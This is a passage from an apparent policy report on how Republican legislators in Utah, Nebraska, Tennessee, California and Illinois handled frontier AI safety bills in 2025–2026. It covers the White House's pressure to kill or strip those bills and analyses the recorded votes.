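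Fiefia responded mildly. In a statement to Axios, he thanked the White House for its engagement and said he hoped for common ground. He told KUER that he saw the start of "a future partnership and dialogue" and no attempt to shut him down, which is hard to reconcile with a memo that ruled out any fix to the bill. He may have wanted to preserve his chances of passing his other AI bills that session.

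Some parents who had lost children were much angrier. The group ParentsRISE! wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to revive the bill, which it called "the bare minimum." The group complained that unelected officials who would not discuss the bill on its merits "have not earned the authority to kill it" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

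### Where the bill died

Utah Public Radio reported that the House set the bill aside, and the legislature's record supports this. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but every action the legislature lists after its introduction took place in the House or its committees. Better Utah Institute's tracker leaves all the Senate stages blank, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the last action as placement in the House's file for bills that did not pass.

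The mistake has two likely sources. The memo went to a Senate leader, which made the bill appear to be pending in the Senate. A reporter may also have confused the bill with HB 438, Fiefia's bill setting rules for companion chatbots, which did die in the Senate. The House passed HB 438 by 68 to 1 on February 20 and sent it to the Senate the same day (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate rejected it on March 5 by 12 votes to 15 (PRIA, 2026).

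Two other details in the coverage need correcting. Utah Public Radio reported that the memo arrived days before Snider's motion, but the list of actions dates the motion a week before the memo. Better Utah's tracker lists February 5 beside "House Floor Vote," but the entry refers to the circling, and PRIA records no votes for or against.

### What other Utah Republicans said

McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, did little to defend it in public. On February 17, he told reporters who asked about the memo that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he would not say what they were. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive, because Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

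House Speaker Mike Schultz gave the fullest explanation, in two versions. In the week after the memo, he told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security." HB 286 doesn't tell the federal government to do anything. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets companies redact anything that would harm national security if published. Schultz may have meant that weapons and cyberattacks are federal subjects. That is a fair point about the public safety plan, but it doesn't apply to the child protection plan.

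By March 2 he was giving a different reason, telling Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and into "troubling" areas of regulation that lawmakers needed more time to work through. The House moved the bill to the Rules Committee the next day.

Cullimore made a more precise objection, that HB 286 would shape a general technology, whereas Utah had regulated particular uses of AI. He had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws and had spoken in similar terms before the memo. *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) reports his view that the executive order would not interfere with Utah's plans to govern how AI interacts with consumers. Margaret Busse, whose state department oversees the AI policy office, made the same distinction between how companies deploy AI and how they develop it.

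Daniel McCay, the Republican state senator whose seat Fiefia was seeking, was glad the bill had failed. He called himself "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations" and told the Associated Press that the bill would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business." The bill's text offers little support for that prediction, just as Lightner's bill offered little for the Mackinac Center's similar prediction about Michigan. A Utah start-up below the revenue threshold would have had almost none of the bill's duties.

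Other Republicans were more supportive of regulation, though they did not campaign for this bill. Governor Spencer Cox defended states' authority to regulate AI. Aimee Winder Newton, who directs the state's Office of Families, doubted that technology companies would "come to the table unless they're forced to."

### How much the memo mattered

National coverage treats the memo as decisive, but the direct evidence for this is limited. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) attributes the lack of a vote to the administration's intervention, and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes a bill that "died under federal pressure." No legislator has said publicly that the memo changed a vote, and Snider's reason for circling the bill on February 5 is not publicly known.

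White House pressure may still have come before the hold. Axios first reported the memo, and KUER was covering it by February 19, so Axios must have published between February 12 and 19. The two weeks of conversations Axios described would then have started between about January 29 and February 5. House leaders could have known of the administration's opposition when they circled the bill, though nobody has reported that they did.

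Eight days after the memo, the House passed HB 438 almost unanimously. Fiefia also sponsored that bill, legislative leaders backed it, and it placed its own duties on AI companies. So House Republicans were still willing to regulate AI and had not turned against Fiefia. But HB 438 differed from his other bill in two ways. It dealt with how chatbots treat their users, which suited Cullimore's preference for regulating uses, and the White House had not sent a memo against it. We can't tell from this comparison which of the two differences mattered.

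Schultz's remarks are the best evidence that the memo had an effect, because he cited the administration's concerns himself and repeated its point about national security without being able to tie it to the bill's text. But Cullimore's distinction between uses and development predated the memo. Most likely, Republican leaders already had doubts about the frontier half of the bill, and White House opposition gave them a good reason not to work through those doubts before March 6. Fiefia had shown in committee that he would give up provisions to win votes, but the administration offered no terms for him to negotiate.

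In March a group of state lawmakers sent the White House a letter that cited news coverage of the Utah bill and asked it to stop blocking state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI* (2026) reproduces the letter. By April, according to Riccardi, the administration's resistance had also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, both under Republican control. Fiefia told KSL after the session that HB 286 had been "meant to start an important conversation" and that he would refine it with industry before the next session.

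## Nebraska and Tennessee frontier bills rewritten as chatbot bills

Over eight days in January 2026, Doug Fiefia's bill reached the Utah House and Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee introduced their own frontier AI safety bills. Fiefia's bill kept its frontier duties until it died. Legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee cut those duties from their bills, kept only rules for chatbots, and then let the bills die anyway. Tennessee's Senate sponsor said openly that the White House had suggested the cuts. The evidence that the White House also suggested Nebraska's cuts is much weaker.

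### Tanya Storer's bill in Nebraska

State Senator Tanya Storer of Whitman introduced LB 1083 on January 15, with Carolyn Bosn as cosponsor. Both are Republicans, but candidates for Nebraska's legislature appear on the ballot without party labels, and LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) lists the bill's sponsorship as nonpartisan.

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) uses California's compute threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Like Fiefia's bill, it adds duties about minors. A company would have to publish a "public safety and child protection plan" covering catastrophic risk if it was a large frontier developer, harm to minors if it was a large chatbot provider, and both if it was both.

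Storer's bill closed the gap in the Utah bill's child protection duty through its definition of a large chatbot provider. It covered any company with at least $25 million in annual revenue whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors, no matter who trained the underlying model.

Official pages give different user thresholds. The bill's text, which is authoritative, sets the threshold at one million monthly users and doesn't limit the count to users in the United States. The Nebraska Legislature's news report, *AI safety regulations considered*, also gives one million a month, but its *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) gives 10 million users in the United States. The committee statement also misapplies the term "trusting party" to chatbot platforms, when the amendment it summarizes uses the term for their users.

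Nebraska's frontier bill would have given most of the oversight to the attorney general. Companies would have reported safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and large frontier developers would have sent it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. From 2027, the attorney general could also have changed the definitions of a frontier model and the covered companies by regulation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes. This would have allowed the definitions to be updated as training methods became cheaper, but it would also have let one official decide which companies the law covers.

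The maximum fine was $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider. Employees of either would have had a year to sue over retaliation. The bill also set up a fund for juvenile mental health services but gave it no money, since fines go to schools under Nebraska's constitution.

### The "light approach"

Storer presented the bill to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee on February 9. She called it a "light approach" that would not stifle start-ups, because it applied only to the largest developers, and said that companies already doing the right thing should have no trouble complying. She said Nebraska could lead "not with heavy-handed regulation, but with transparency." She also cited recent cases of teenagers who had taken their own lives with a chatbot's encouragement.

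The description fits the frontier half of the bill, which would have had companies write their own plans and would not have required anyone's approval to release a model. It fits the chatbot half less well, because that half would have covered companies with $25 million in revenue, which are not among the largest developers. A start-up with a few thousand users would still have had no duties.

Storer also told the committee that the bill complied with Trump's executive order because the order allowed states to regulate AI as it relates to minors. But the order's child-safety exception is narrow and would not have covered the half of the bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

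Seven other people testified in favor and nobody testified against. One was Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had also spoken for Sarah Lightner's bill in Michigan. He argued that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, so the state should let developers write their own and hold them to their promises. Bebe Strnad of the attorney general's office made a similar argument, adding that the state could not ignore the stories of tragic outcomes "and do nothing." Her office would have enforced the law, so her testimony also meant that it was willing to do so.

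Nate Grasz spoke for the Nebraska Family Alliance, a conservative Christian policy group, and Marion Miner for the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Both also testified for LB 939, the chatbot bill that later replaced Storer's. Their support for LB 1083 shows that socially conservative groups were willing to support a bill that included frontier duties, though those duties may not have been their reason for testifying.

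### A narrower and harsher bill

On February 19 Storer named LB 1083 as her priority bill, a designation that improves a bill's chances of reaching floor debate in Nebraska. The committee then voted 7 to 0, with one member absent, to advance it with an amendment that struck every section. The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026) replaces those sections with the text of Senator Dave Murman's LB 939, called the Saving Human Connection Act.

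| | LB 1083 as introduced | After the committee's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers; chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users | Any platform that operates or distributes generative AI |
| Plan for catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Risk summary with each new frontier model | Yes | No |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
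| Incident reports to the attorney general | Within 15 days | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Protection of minors | A published plan that the company writes | No human-like chatbots for minors, enforced by age checks |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $10,000 |
| Lawsuits by users | No new right to sue | $100 to $10,000 per user per incident, or actual damages if higher |
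| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

Storer had wanted companies to describe their own precautions, but the replacement would have regulated how they designed their products. Minors could not have used chatbots that claimed to have feelings or tried to build an emotional relationship with them. Adults would have had to ask for these features unprompted, and chatbots with them would have had to display a notice every thirty minutes that they were not human.

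The replacement also had no minimum company size. If 100,000 users joined a class action over one incident each, the minimum damages would have been $10 million. Storer's argument that the bill was light and spared start-ups did not fit this version.

LB 1083 reached the first stage of floor debate on March 24 with the amendment attached. It never got a floor vote, and the legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, which kills a bill in Nebraska.

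Nebraska passed a chatbot law that session, but through a different bill. Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, which the committee had heard on the same day as Storer's, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond to users who mention suicide. According to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*, the bill was supported by Google and by Tech Nebraska, an industry association, which liked that users could not sue under it. Legislators put parts of it into another bill, LB 525, which passed 49 to 0 with Storer and Bosn in favor (FastDemocracy, 2026). Governor Jim Pillen signed LB 525, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

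Neither unanimous vote shows support for frontier duties, because the text that the seven committee members advanced had none and LB 525 was a chatbot law. Nebraska's senators never cast a recorded vote on the frontier half of Storer's bill, so the evidence that Republicans there supported it is the two sponsors' names and Storer's testimony.

### Whether the White House changed the Nebraska bill

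Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to push for changes to their bills. Sources familiar with the talks described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. An unnamed Republican state legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be." Another source said the bills had simply come up in broader conversations about the president's priorities. Storer did not respond to Axios.

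The story doesn't date the Nebraska conversation, so it is hard to say whether that conversation caused the amendment, which is dated March 11. White House officials would probably have had to reach someone in Nebraska by then to have prompted the amendment. They could have, since they had sent their memo against the Utah bill on February 12. But Storer made LB 1083 her priority a week after that memo, so if she knew of the memo, it had not yet deterred her. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* includes Nebraska among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed "following federal pressure," but it doesn't date the pressure either.

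The amendment's content also fits poorly with the theory. The administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" national policy, so it would have been odd for it to ask for a bill that covered companies of every size and exposed them to class actions. Officials may have asked only for the frontier duties to be removed and left the committee to decide what would replace them.

Ordinary legislative procedure could also explain the Nebraska rewrite, since floor time is scarce and a committee can use one senator's priority bill to carry another senator's text. Based on the available dates, White House influence in Nebraska is plausible but unproven.

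### The Tennessee bill

In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager of Kingston and Representative Jason Zachary of Knoxville, the deputy speaker of the House, sponsored the bill. Zachary filed HB 1898 on January 22, and Yager carried the identical SB 2171. It had the same title as Didech's bill in Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. UCB Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* reported that Yager and Zachary introduced it to protect children and families from the growing risks of AI.

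LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) describes duties similar to those in Nebraska's bill, with the same thresholds for frontier developers and chatbot providers. The main differences were that Tennessee's bill required separate plans for public safety and child safety, and that fines for large frontier developers rose to $3 million for repeat violations.

Zachary argued for both halves of the bill. Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026), a machine-written summary of a House Commerce Committee hearing, quotes him calling it "the AI protection bill." He wanted companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. He also said that two out of three teenagers use AI and that Tennessee should act without waiting for Congress. When members asked about conflict with federal rules, he said the bill would recognize compliance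 with them.

According to MultiState, Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24, "Dear to my heart, it protects children," and then recounted stories of families that companion chatbots had harmed.

By the end of March three House panels had approved the bill without dissent. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) gives the votes:

- 7 to 0 in the Banking and Consumer Affairs Subcommittee on March 18;
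- 20 to 0 in the Commerce Committee on March 25;
- 11 to 0 in the Government Operations Committee on March 30.

FastDemocracy (2026) also lists a 9 to 0 vote without naming the committee, which was most likely Senate Judiciary. The House panels had considered only minor amendments, such as exempting customer-service software and video game chatbots, and delaying the start to July 2027. The frontier duties were still in the text. These votes are the best evidence that Tennessee Republicans were willing to support those duties, although a member who cared only about the child-safety half of the bill would have voted the same way.

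### The call on April 7

On April 7, Yager told the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee that the White House had called about the bill that morning. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, and the new amendment would "delete some portions of the bill." He said the bill now regulated only chatbots and would no longer cover a company just for being a frontier developer.

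The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026) places these remarks on the Senate floor, but Axios and Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026) both place them in committee. The committee adopted the amendment and advanced the bill 6 to 3.

The rewrite happened quickly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) dates the state's fiscal memo on the new text to April 7, the day of the call. Either staff drafted the amendment and estimated its cost within hours, or talks had begun earlier. The drafters could work fast because the bill already had separate plans for public safety and child safety, so they could remove one and leave the other almost intact.

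A comparison of LegiList's summary with the official one in the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) shows what Tennessee lost.

| Duty or penalty | As introduced | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a public safety plan on catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Removed |
| Publish a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | Large frontier developers | Removed |
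| Report theft of model weights, loss of control and similar incidents within 15 days | Frontier developers of any size | Removed |
| Alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developers of any size | Removed |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months | Large frontier developers | Removed |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier developers and large chatbot providers | Removed |
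| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Large frontier developers | Removed |
| Publish and follow a child safety plan | Large chatbot providers | Kept |
| Publish a summary of child safety assessments with each new model | Large chatbot providers | Kept, with exceptions for some modified models |
| Report child safety incidents within 15 days | Large chatbot providers | Kept |
| Make no misleading statements about child safety | Large chatbot providers | Kept |
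| Fines of up to $50,000 | Large chatbot providers | Kept |

The child-safety half stayed nearly intact, apparently losing only the requirement that a company's plan explain how it uses national and international standards. For companies such as OpenAI, which both train frontier models and run popular chatbots, the penalties changed more than the duties did. Their maximum fine fell from millions of dollars for breaking the frontier rules to $50,000 per violation.

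The rewrite kept the phrase "a frontier developer's foundation model" from the original bill and defined a child safety risk as one that comes from such a model inside a chatbot. A company running a companion chatbot on a smaller developer's model could therefore have argued that it had no child safety risk to plan for. It would still have had to report incidents, because the definition of an incident isn't limited to frontier developers' models.

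Some accounts of the rewritten bill are unreliable. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes an amended bill that still covers frontier developers and catastrophic risk, which matches the earlier committee amendments but not the April 7 rewrite. The article does support Yager's account that the change came from the White House. It reports that Doris told the state's AI advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text incorporated its feedback.

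### A unanimous vote and no law

NetChoice, a technology trade association, testified against the full bill the day before the rewrite. On April 10, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote to the House to oppose its version, which still had the frontier duties. In the letter, *HB 1898* (2026), CCIA called the bill's idea of catastrophic risk outdated and said that California and New York had moved away from similar language, though the bill's definition is nearly the same as the one in California's law.

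CCIA also wrote that the bill would become void once Congress enacted a federal AI framework, and objected that this might take years. The two summaries of the bill describe a more limited rule that lets a company meet its reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. CCIA's argument about child safety was stronger. It argued that companies often build parental controls and similar features into a finished product, so rules aimed at the underlying model apply at the wrong stage. The rewrite left only duties on companies that offer chatbots to the public, which partly met that objection.

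The House took up the bill on April 16. It voted 92 to 1, with one member not voting, to adopt the rewrite, which removed the frontier duties, and then passed the amended bill 94 to 0. The final vote therefore doesn't show Republican support for a frontier AI safety bill. Some members who voted for the rewrite may have preferred the original and accepted the change to save the rest of the bill, but the roll call doesn't identify them.

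The sponsor list has the same weakness. LegiScan counts 15 Republicans and one Democrat, and at least one of them became a sponsor on the day the House passed the rewritten bill.

On April 15, the day before the House vote, the Senate sent its version, SB 2171, back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) marks the bill dead on April 24. The House version reached the Senate on April 20 and received only a first reading. No senator is known to have publicly explained the return to committee. BillTrack50 lists two new amendments dated April 14, so members may still have been arguing over the text.

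Yager's statement is strong evidence that the White House caused the removal of the frontier duties, but it is not evidence that the White House blocked the rest of the bill, which was consistent with the administration's stated willingness to leave child safety to the states. Yager accepted the cuts, but his bill still did not pass the Senate.

The *Research Plan* (2026) of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) confirms that neither version passed. Only one of the session's chatbot bills passed with its rules intact. It bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Legislators turned two others into studies. One of those would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide, and the commission expects to finish its report on that subject in January 2027.

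### White House contacts in other states

The administration also intervened against Republican AI bills unrelated to frontier safety. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the administration contacted Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, in February about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, even though the bill included protections for minors.

A bill by Missouri State Senator Joe Nicola would make the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. Two fellow Republicans held it up because they feared losing federal broadband money under Trump's executive order. The Daily Signal puts the sum at almost $90 million and MultiState at $900 million. Nicola said he then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him the bill was too broad and some of its penalties were "a bit steep." Nicola disagreed but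 began an eleventh version. He told the Daily Signal that the threat to withhold funds "makes me want to push back even harder."

These conversations differed from the administration's approach in Utah, where its memo had called Fiefia's bill unfixable and offered no terms. By April, officials were telling sponsors which parts they objected to, which gave Republican sponsors something to negotiate over. But in Tennessee, the White House wanted to remove everything that made the bill a frontier AI safety bill.

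A person involved in the Tennessee bill told the Daily Signal that the calls had also "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" over the federal law the administration wanted, because that law needed the support of Republicans including Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri.

Louisiana may have had a similar bill in 2026, SB 474, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act. LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB1898* (2026) lists it with California's SB 53 among bills similar to Tennessee's, but the list is weak evidence because it also includes a Colorado bill on rural and frontier hospitals. This report doesn't count SB 474 as a Republican frontier bill because the title doesn't establish that it put duties on frontier developers or that a Republican sponsored it.

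## Republican votes for bills written by Democrats

No frontier AI bill written by a Republican reached a final floor vote with its frontier duties intact, but several Democratic bills did. Republicans who voted on those bills had to take a position on duties such as safety plans and incident reports. The clearest records are from California, where six Assembly Republicans voted for the final version of SB 1047 or SB 53, and Illinois, where at least 44 Republican legislators voted for SB 315.

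The Illinois figure is a minimum, calculated by subtracting the number of Democratic seats from the number of yes votes. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House, so at least 12 of the 52 senators who voted yes must be Republicans. The same subtraction gives at least 32 Republicans in the House. It also works for the California Senate, where Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats in 2025.

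| Bill and version | Vote | Total | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | California Assembly, August 28, 2024 | 48–16 | Devon Mathis, Marie Waldron |
| SB 53, early | California Senate committee, March 25, 2025 | 13–0 | Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, Suzette Valladares |
| SB 53, early | California Senate, May 28, 2025 | 37–0 | At least 7 |
| SB 53, final | California Assembly committee, September 11, 2025 | 12–1 | Diane Dixon |
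| SB 53, final | California Assembly, September 12, 2025 | 59–7 | Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson, Kate Sanchez |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate, May 21, 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 |
| SB 315 | Illinois House, May 27, 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 |

No Republican cosponsored either California bill. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three coauthors of SB 1047, all Democrats, and LegiScan lists two sponsors of SB 53, both Democrats. The "Broadly Bipartisan" label on the Illinois bill implies that some Republicans cosponsored it.

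### Devon Mathis and SB 1047

SB 1047 was the more demanding and more bitterly contested of Wiener's two bills. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the 48 Assembly members who voted for it, of whom only Mathis and Waldron were Republicans. Brian Maienschein, who also voted for it, had left the Republican Party in 2019.

Wiener's office announced the result that day as a "bipartisan 49-15 vote," one vote off the official count on each side. The Assembly sometimes lets members change their recorded votes after a roll call, which probably explains the difference. The vote was bipartisan, though only two Republicans voted for the bill.

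Mathis spoke for the bill on the floor. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, he said it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something," and that the last thing Californians needed was "for a power grid to go out, for water systems to go out." His reason closely matches the bill's purpose, since attacks on infrastructure were among the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The quoted remarks do not mention children, who were central to the case Republican sponsors later made in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

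OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047. Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk had supported it that week. Mathis's vote for the bill put him at odds with most of the industry and nearly all of his own caucus.

Two facts limit what we can infer from the vote. Neither Mathis nor Waldron was running for another Assembly term, so neither would have to defend it to Republican primary voters. Democrats also supplied 46 votes, more than the 41 the bill needed. Waldron is not known to have explained her vote.

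Mathis's Republican successor, Alexandra Macedo, and Waldron's, Carl DeMaio, both voted against SB 53, Wiener's milder bill, a year later. District pressure therefore probably doesn't explain Mathis's and Waldron's votes.

The Senate totals on SB 1047 are harder to interpret. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, a vote that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) also records. Democrats held exactly 32 seats at the time, so they could have cast all the yes votes. But Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice described the floor votes in both houses as bipartisan, which suggests that at least one Republican senator voted yes in May.

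On August 29 the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9. Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats earlier that month, and the California State Senate (2024) lists her as a Republican on the day of the vote. Her switch gave the Republicans nine seats, matching the number of no votes. The totals are consistent with a party-line vote but don't prove one.

### How a unanimous vote on SB 53 came apart

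At least seven Republican senators voted for SB 53 in May 2025, when nobody voted against it. In September, the Senate passed the final version 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). If the eight opponents were all Republicans, at least five of them had voted yes in May.

They may not have changed their minds, because Wiener added the transparency duties only after the May vote. The version they supported dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed both among the bill's subjects in mid-July.

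Earlier in the spring, a Senate committee had recommended SB 53 for the consent calendar, a list of bills that pass without debate because they seem uncontroversial. Jones, then the Senate's Republican leader, had already voted for it in another committee, along with Ochoa Bogh and Valladares, according to FastDemocracy.

Opposition to SB 1047 had also grown as it moved through the legislature.

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
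|---|---|---|
| Senate committees | No votes against | No votes against |
| First Senate floor vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly committees | 8–0, 9–1, 11–3 | 12–0, 9–0, 11–1, 12–1 |
| Assembly floor | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

A stricter text can explain the growing opposition to SB 53, but not to SB 1047, which became less strict. In August 2024, Wiener removed the bill's penalty of perjury, limited the attorney general's power to sue, and narrowed the role of the AI agency it would have created, but opposition in the Assembly still grew. Greater attention to the bill is a more likely cause. By late summer, large companies and national politicians had denounced it, and legislators knew that the next vote would send it to the governor.

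An early yes vote can be weak evidence of a member's support for a bill, even if the text doesn't get stricter later, because the member may not yet have heard from anyone who objects.

### Diane Dixon and the Republican split

On the Assembly floor, four of the 20 Republicans voted for SB 53 and seven voted against it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025). The other nine did not vote. No Democrat voted against the bill.

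Those nine were probably avoiding the vote. All of them voted on the gambling bill that the journal records just before SB 53, and five voted on the energy bill just after it. A California bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but leaves less of a record. By contrast, Tina McKinnor, a Democrat who had voted for SB 53 in committee the day before, missed all three votes, so she had most likely just stepped out.

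All 20 Republicans, including the four who voted for SB 53, had voted against Wiener's transportation bill, SB 63, earlier that day. The four votes for SB 53 therefore reflected a choice about that bill rather than general support for Wiener, which makes them more informative than yes votes on a bill that passed unanimously.

Dixon's record is the fullest of the four. She was vice chair of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which heard the nearly finished bill on September 11. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that she was the only Republican there to vote for it. Macedo voted no, while DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote. Dixon then voted yes again on the floor. She also cast the only vote against a budget bill on greenhouse gases that day, so she seems willing to vote alone.

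She had not supported SB 1047 a year earlier. Dixon and Sanchez were in the Assembly in August 2024, and neither is among the 48 members who voted for it. Gonzalez and Johnson had not yet been elected. Mathis and Waldron left before SB 53 came up, so no Assembly Republican has voted for the final version of both bills.

Dixon and Sanchez may have rejected SB 1047 because it required companies to be able to shut a model down, and accepted SB 53 because it relied on published plans instead. Newsom also vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. But neither Republican is known to have explained her votes. SB 53 was much less contentious by September, and a member who disliked SB 1047 mainly because of the controversy might have voted the same way.

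### When a yes vote is good evidence

Unanimous votes are routine in state legislatures. On the day it passed SB 53, the California Assembly also passed bills on armories and gambling with no votes against, and soon after midnight it passed one on oil spills the same way. SB 1047 was one of hundreds of bills awaiting votes in the last week of its session. Nobody can study that many, so members rely on committee reports, party staff and colleagues they trust, and they tend to vote yes when nobody has raised concerns.

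A yes vote is also hard to interpret when the member doesn't explain it. The member may fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, dislike large technology companies, or owe the sponsor a favor. The member may also support the bill only as amended. Tennessee's House, for example, voted 94 to 0 for a bill that had just lost its frontier duties.

A yes vote deserves more weight when the member:

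- voted on the final text, after critics had made their case;
- broke with most of their party;
- gave a public reason that fits the harms in the bill;
- asked for changes and then supported the result;
- voted the same way on a later bill or a second vote;
- had something to lose, such as a primary election or a donor.

Mathis meets the first three conditions but not the last. Dixon voted twice for the final text and broke with her party, but without a stated reason we can't tell why. A speech from her about weapons or loss of control would be better evidence of her reasons than another yes vote.

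### Illinois

The largest group of Republicans to vote for a frontier AI safety law was in Illinois. In the Associated Press article *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, Levy (2026) reported that the state's SB 315 had "nearly unanimous support." He took this as a sign that Republicans were willing to work with Democrats to fill the gap left by the federal government.

The vote totals support that description. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on May 21 after adopting four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The X Radio reported the vote as 52 to 5. The House passed the bill six days later, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and nobody voted against it.

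These Republicans voted for the most demanding of the three state laws, which is the strictest because of its yearly audits. They did so five months after Trump signed his order against state AI regulation, while California's Republicans voted on SB 53 before he signed it.

Some Senate Republicans had also worked on the text. At a committee hearing, a senator, apparently the Republican leader John Curran, objected that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor," according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Later amendments specified who may carry out an audit, what it should include, and how to protect a company's confidential information.

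WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project. The amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. They also added requirements for large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. The article doesn't specify who asked for which change, but the rules on auditors directly address the objection about the neighbor.

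The delay applies to the heaviest duties, the safety plans and audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these start a year after the whistleblower rules and disclosure statements, which start on January 1, 2027. A Republican who wanted Congress to act first could reasonably see that year as time for it to pass a federal law.

Legislators who bargain over a bill have at least thought about it, so the Senate vote is better evidence than a unanimous vote on a bill nobody discussed. It is still ambiguous, because a senator who voted yes might have thought the amended bill was good, or only that it was less bad than before and would pass anyway. The totals don't show whether Curran was among the 52 or the five.

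The vote was also easier than the one Mathis had faced. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout, according to the Daily Herald, so a Republican could vote for it without opposing the best-known companies it would regulate. Others in the industry objected. On May 20, after the amendments, TechNet's representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Five senators voted against the bill.

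Illinois Republicans could not stop the bill either. It needed 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House, and Democrats had far more than that in each. A minority party that cannot block a bill often gets more by negotiating amendments than by voting no. The White House had good reason to call Republicans in Utah and Tennessee, where they controlled the legislature and their support or opposition decided whether a frontier bill became law, but much less reason to call those in Illinois.

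Trump's opposition may have seemed less threatening by then, too. Levy wrote in June that the White House had shown no sign that it would sue a state over an AI law or withhold money from one. The bill's Senate sponsor, the Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling him that Illinois was "pretty independent." Republicans had more reason than Democrats to worry about the president's reaction, but at least 44 of them voted yes.

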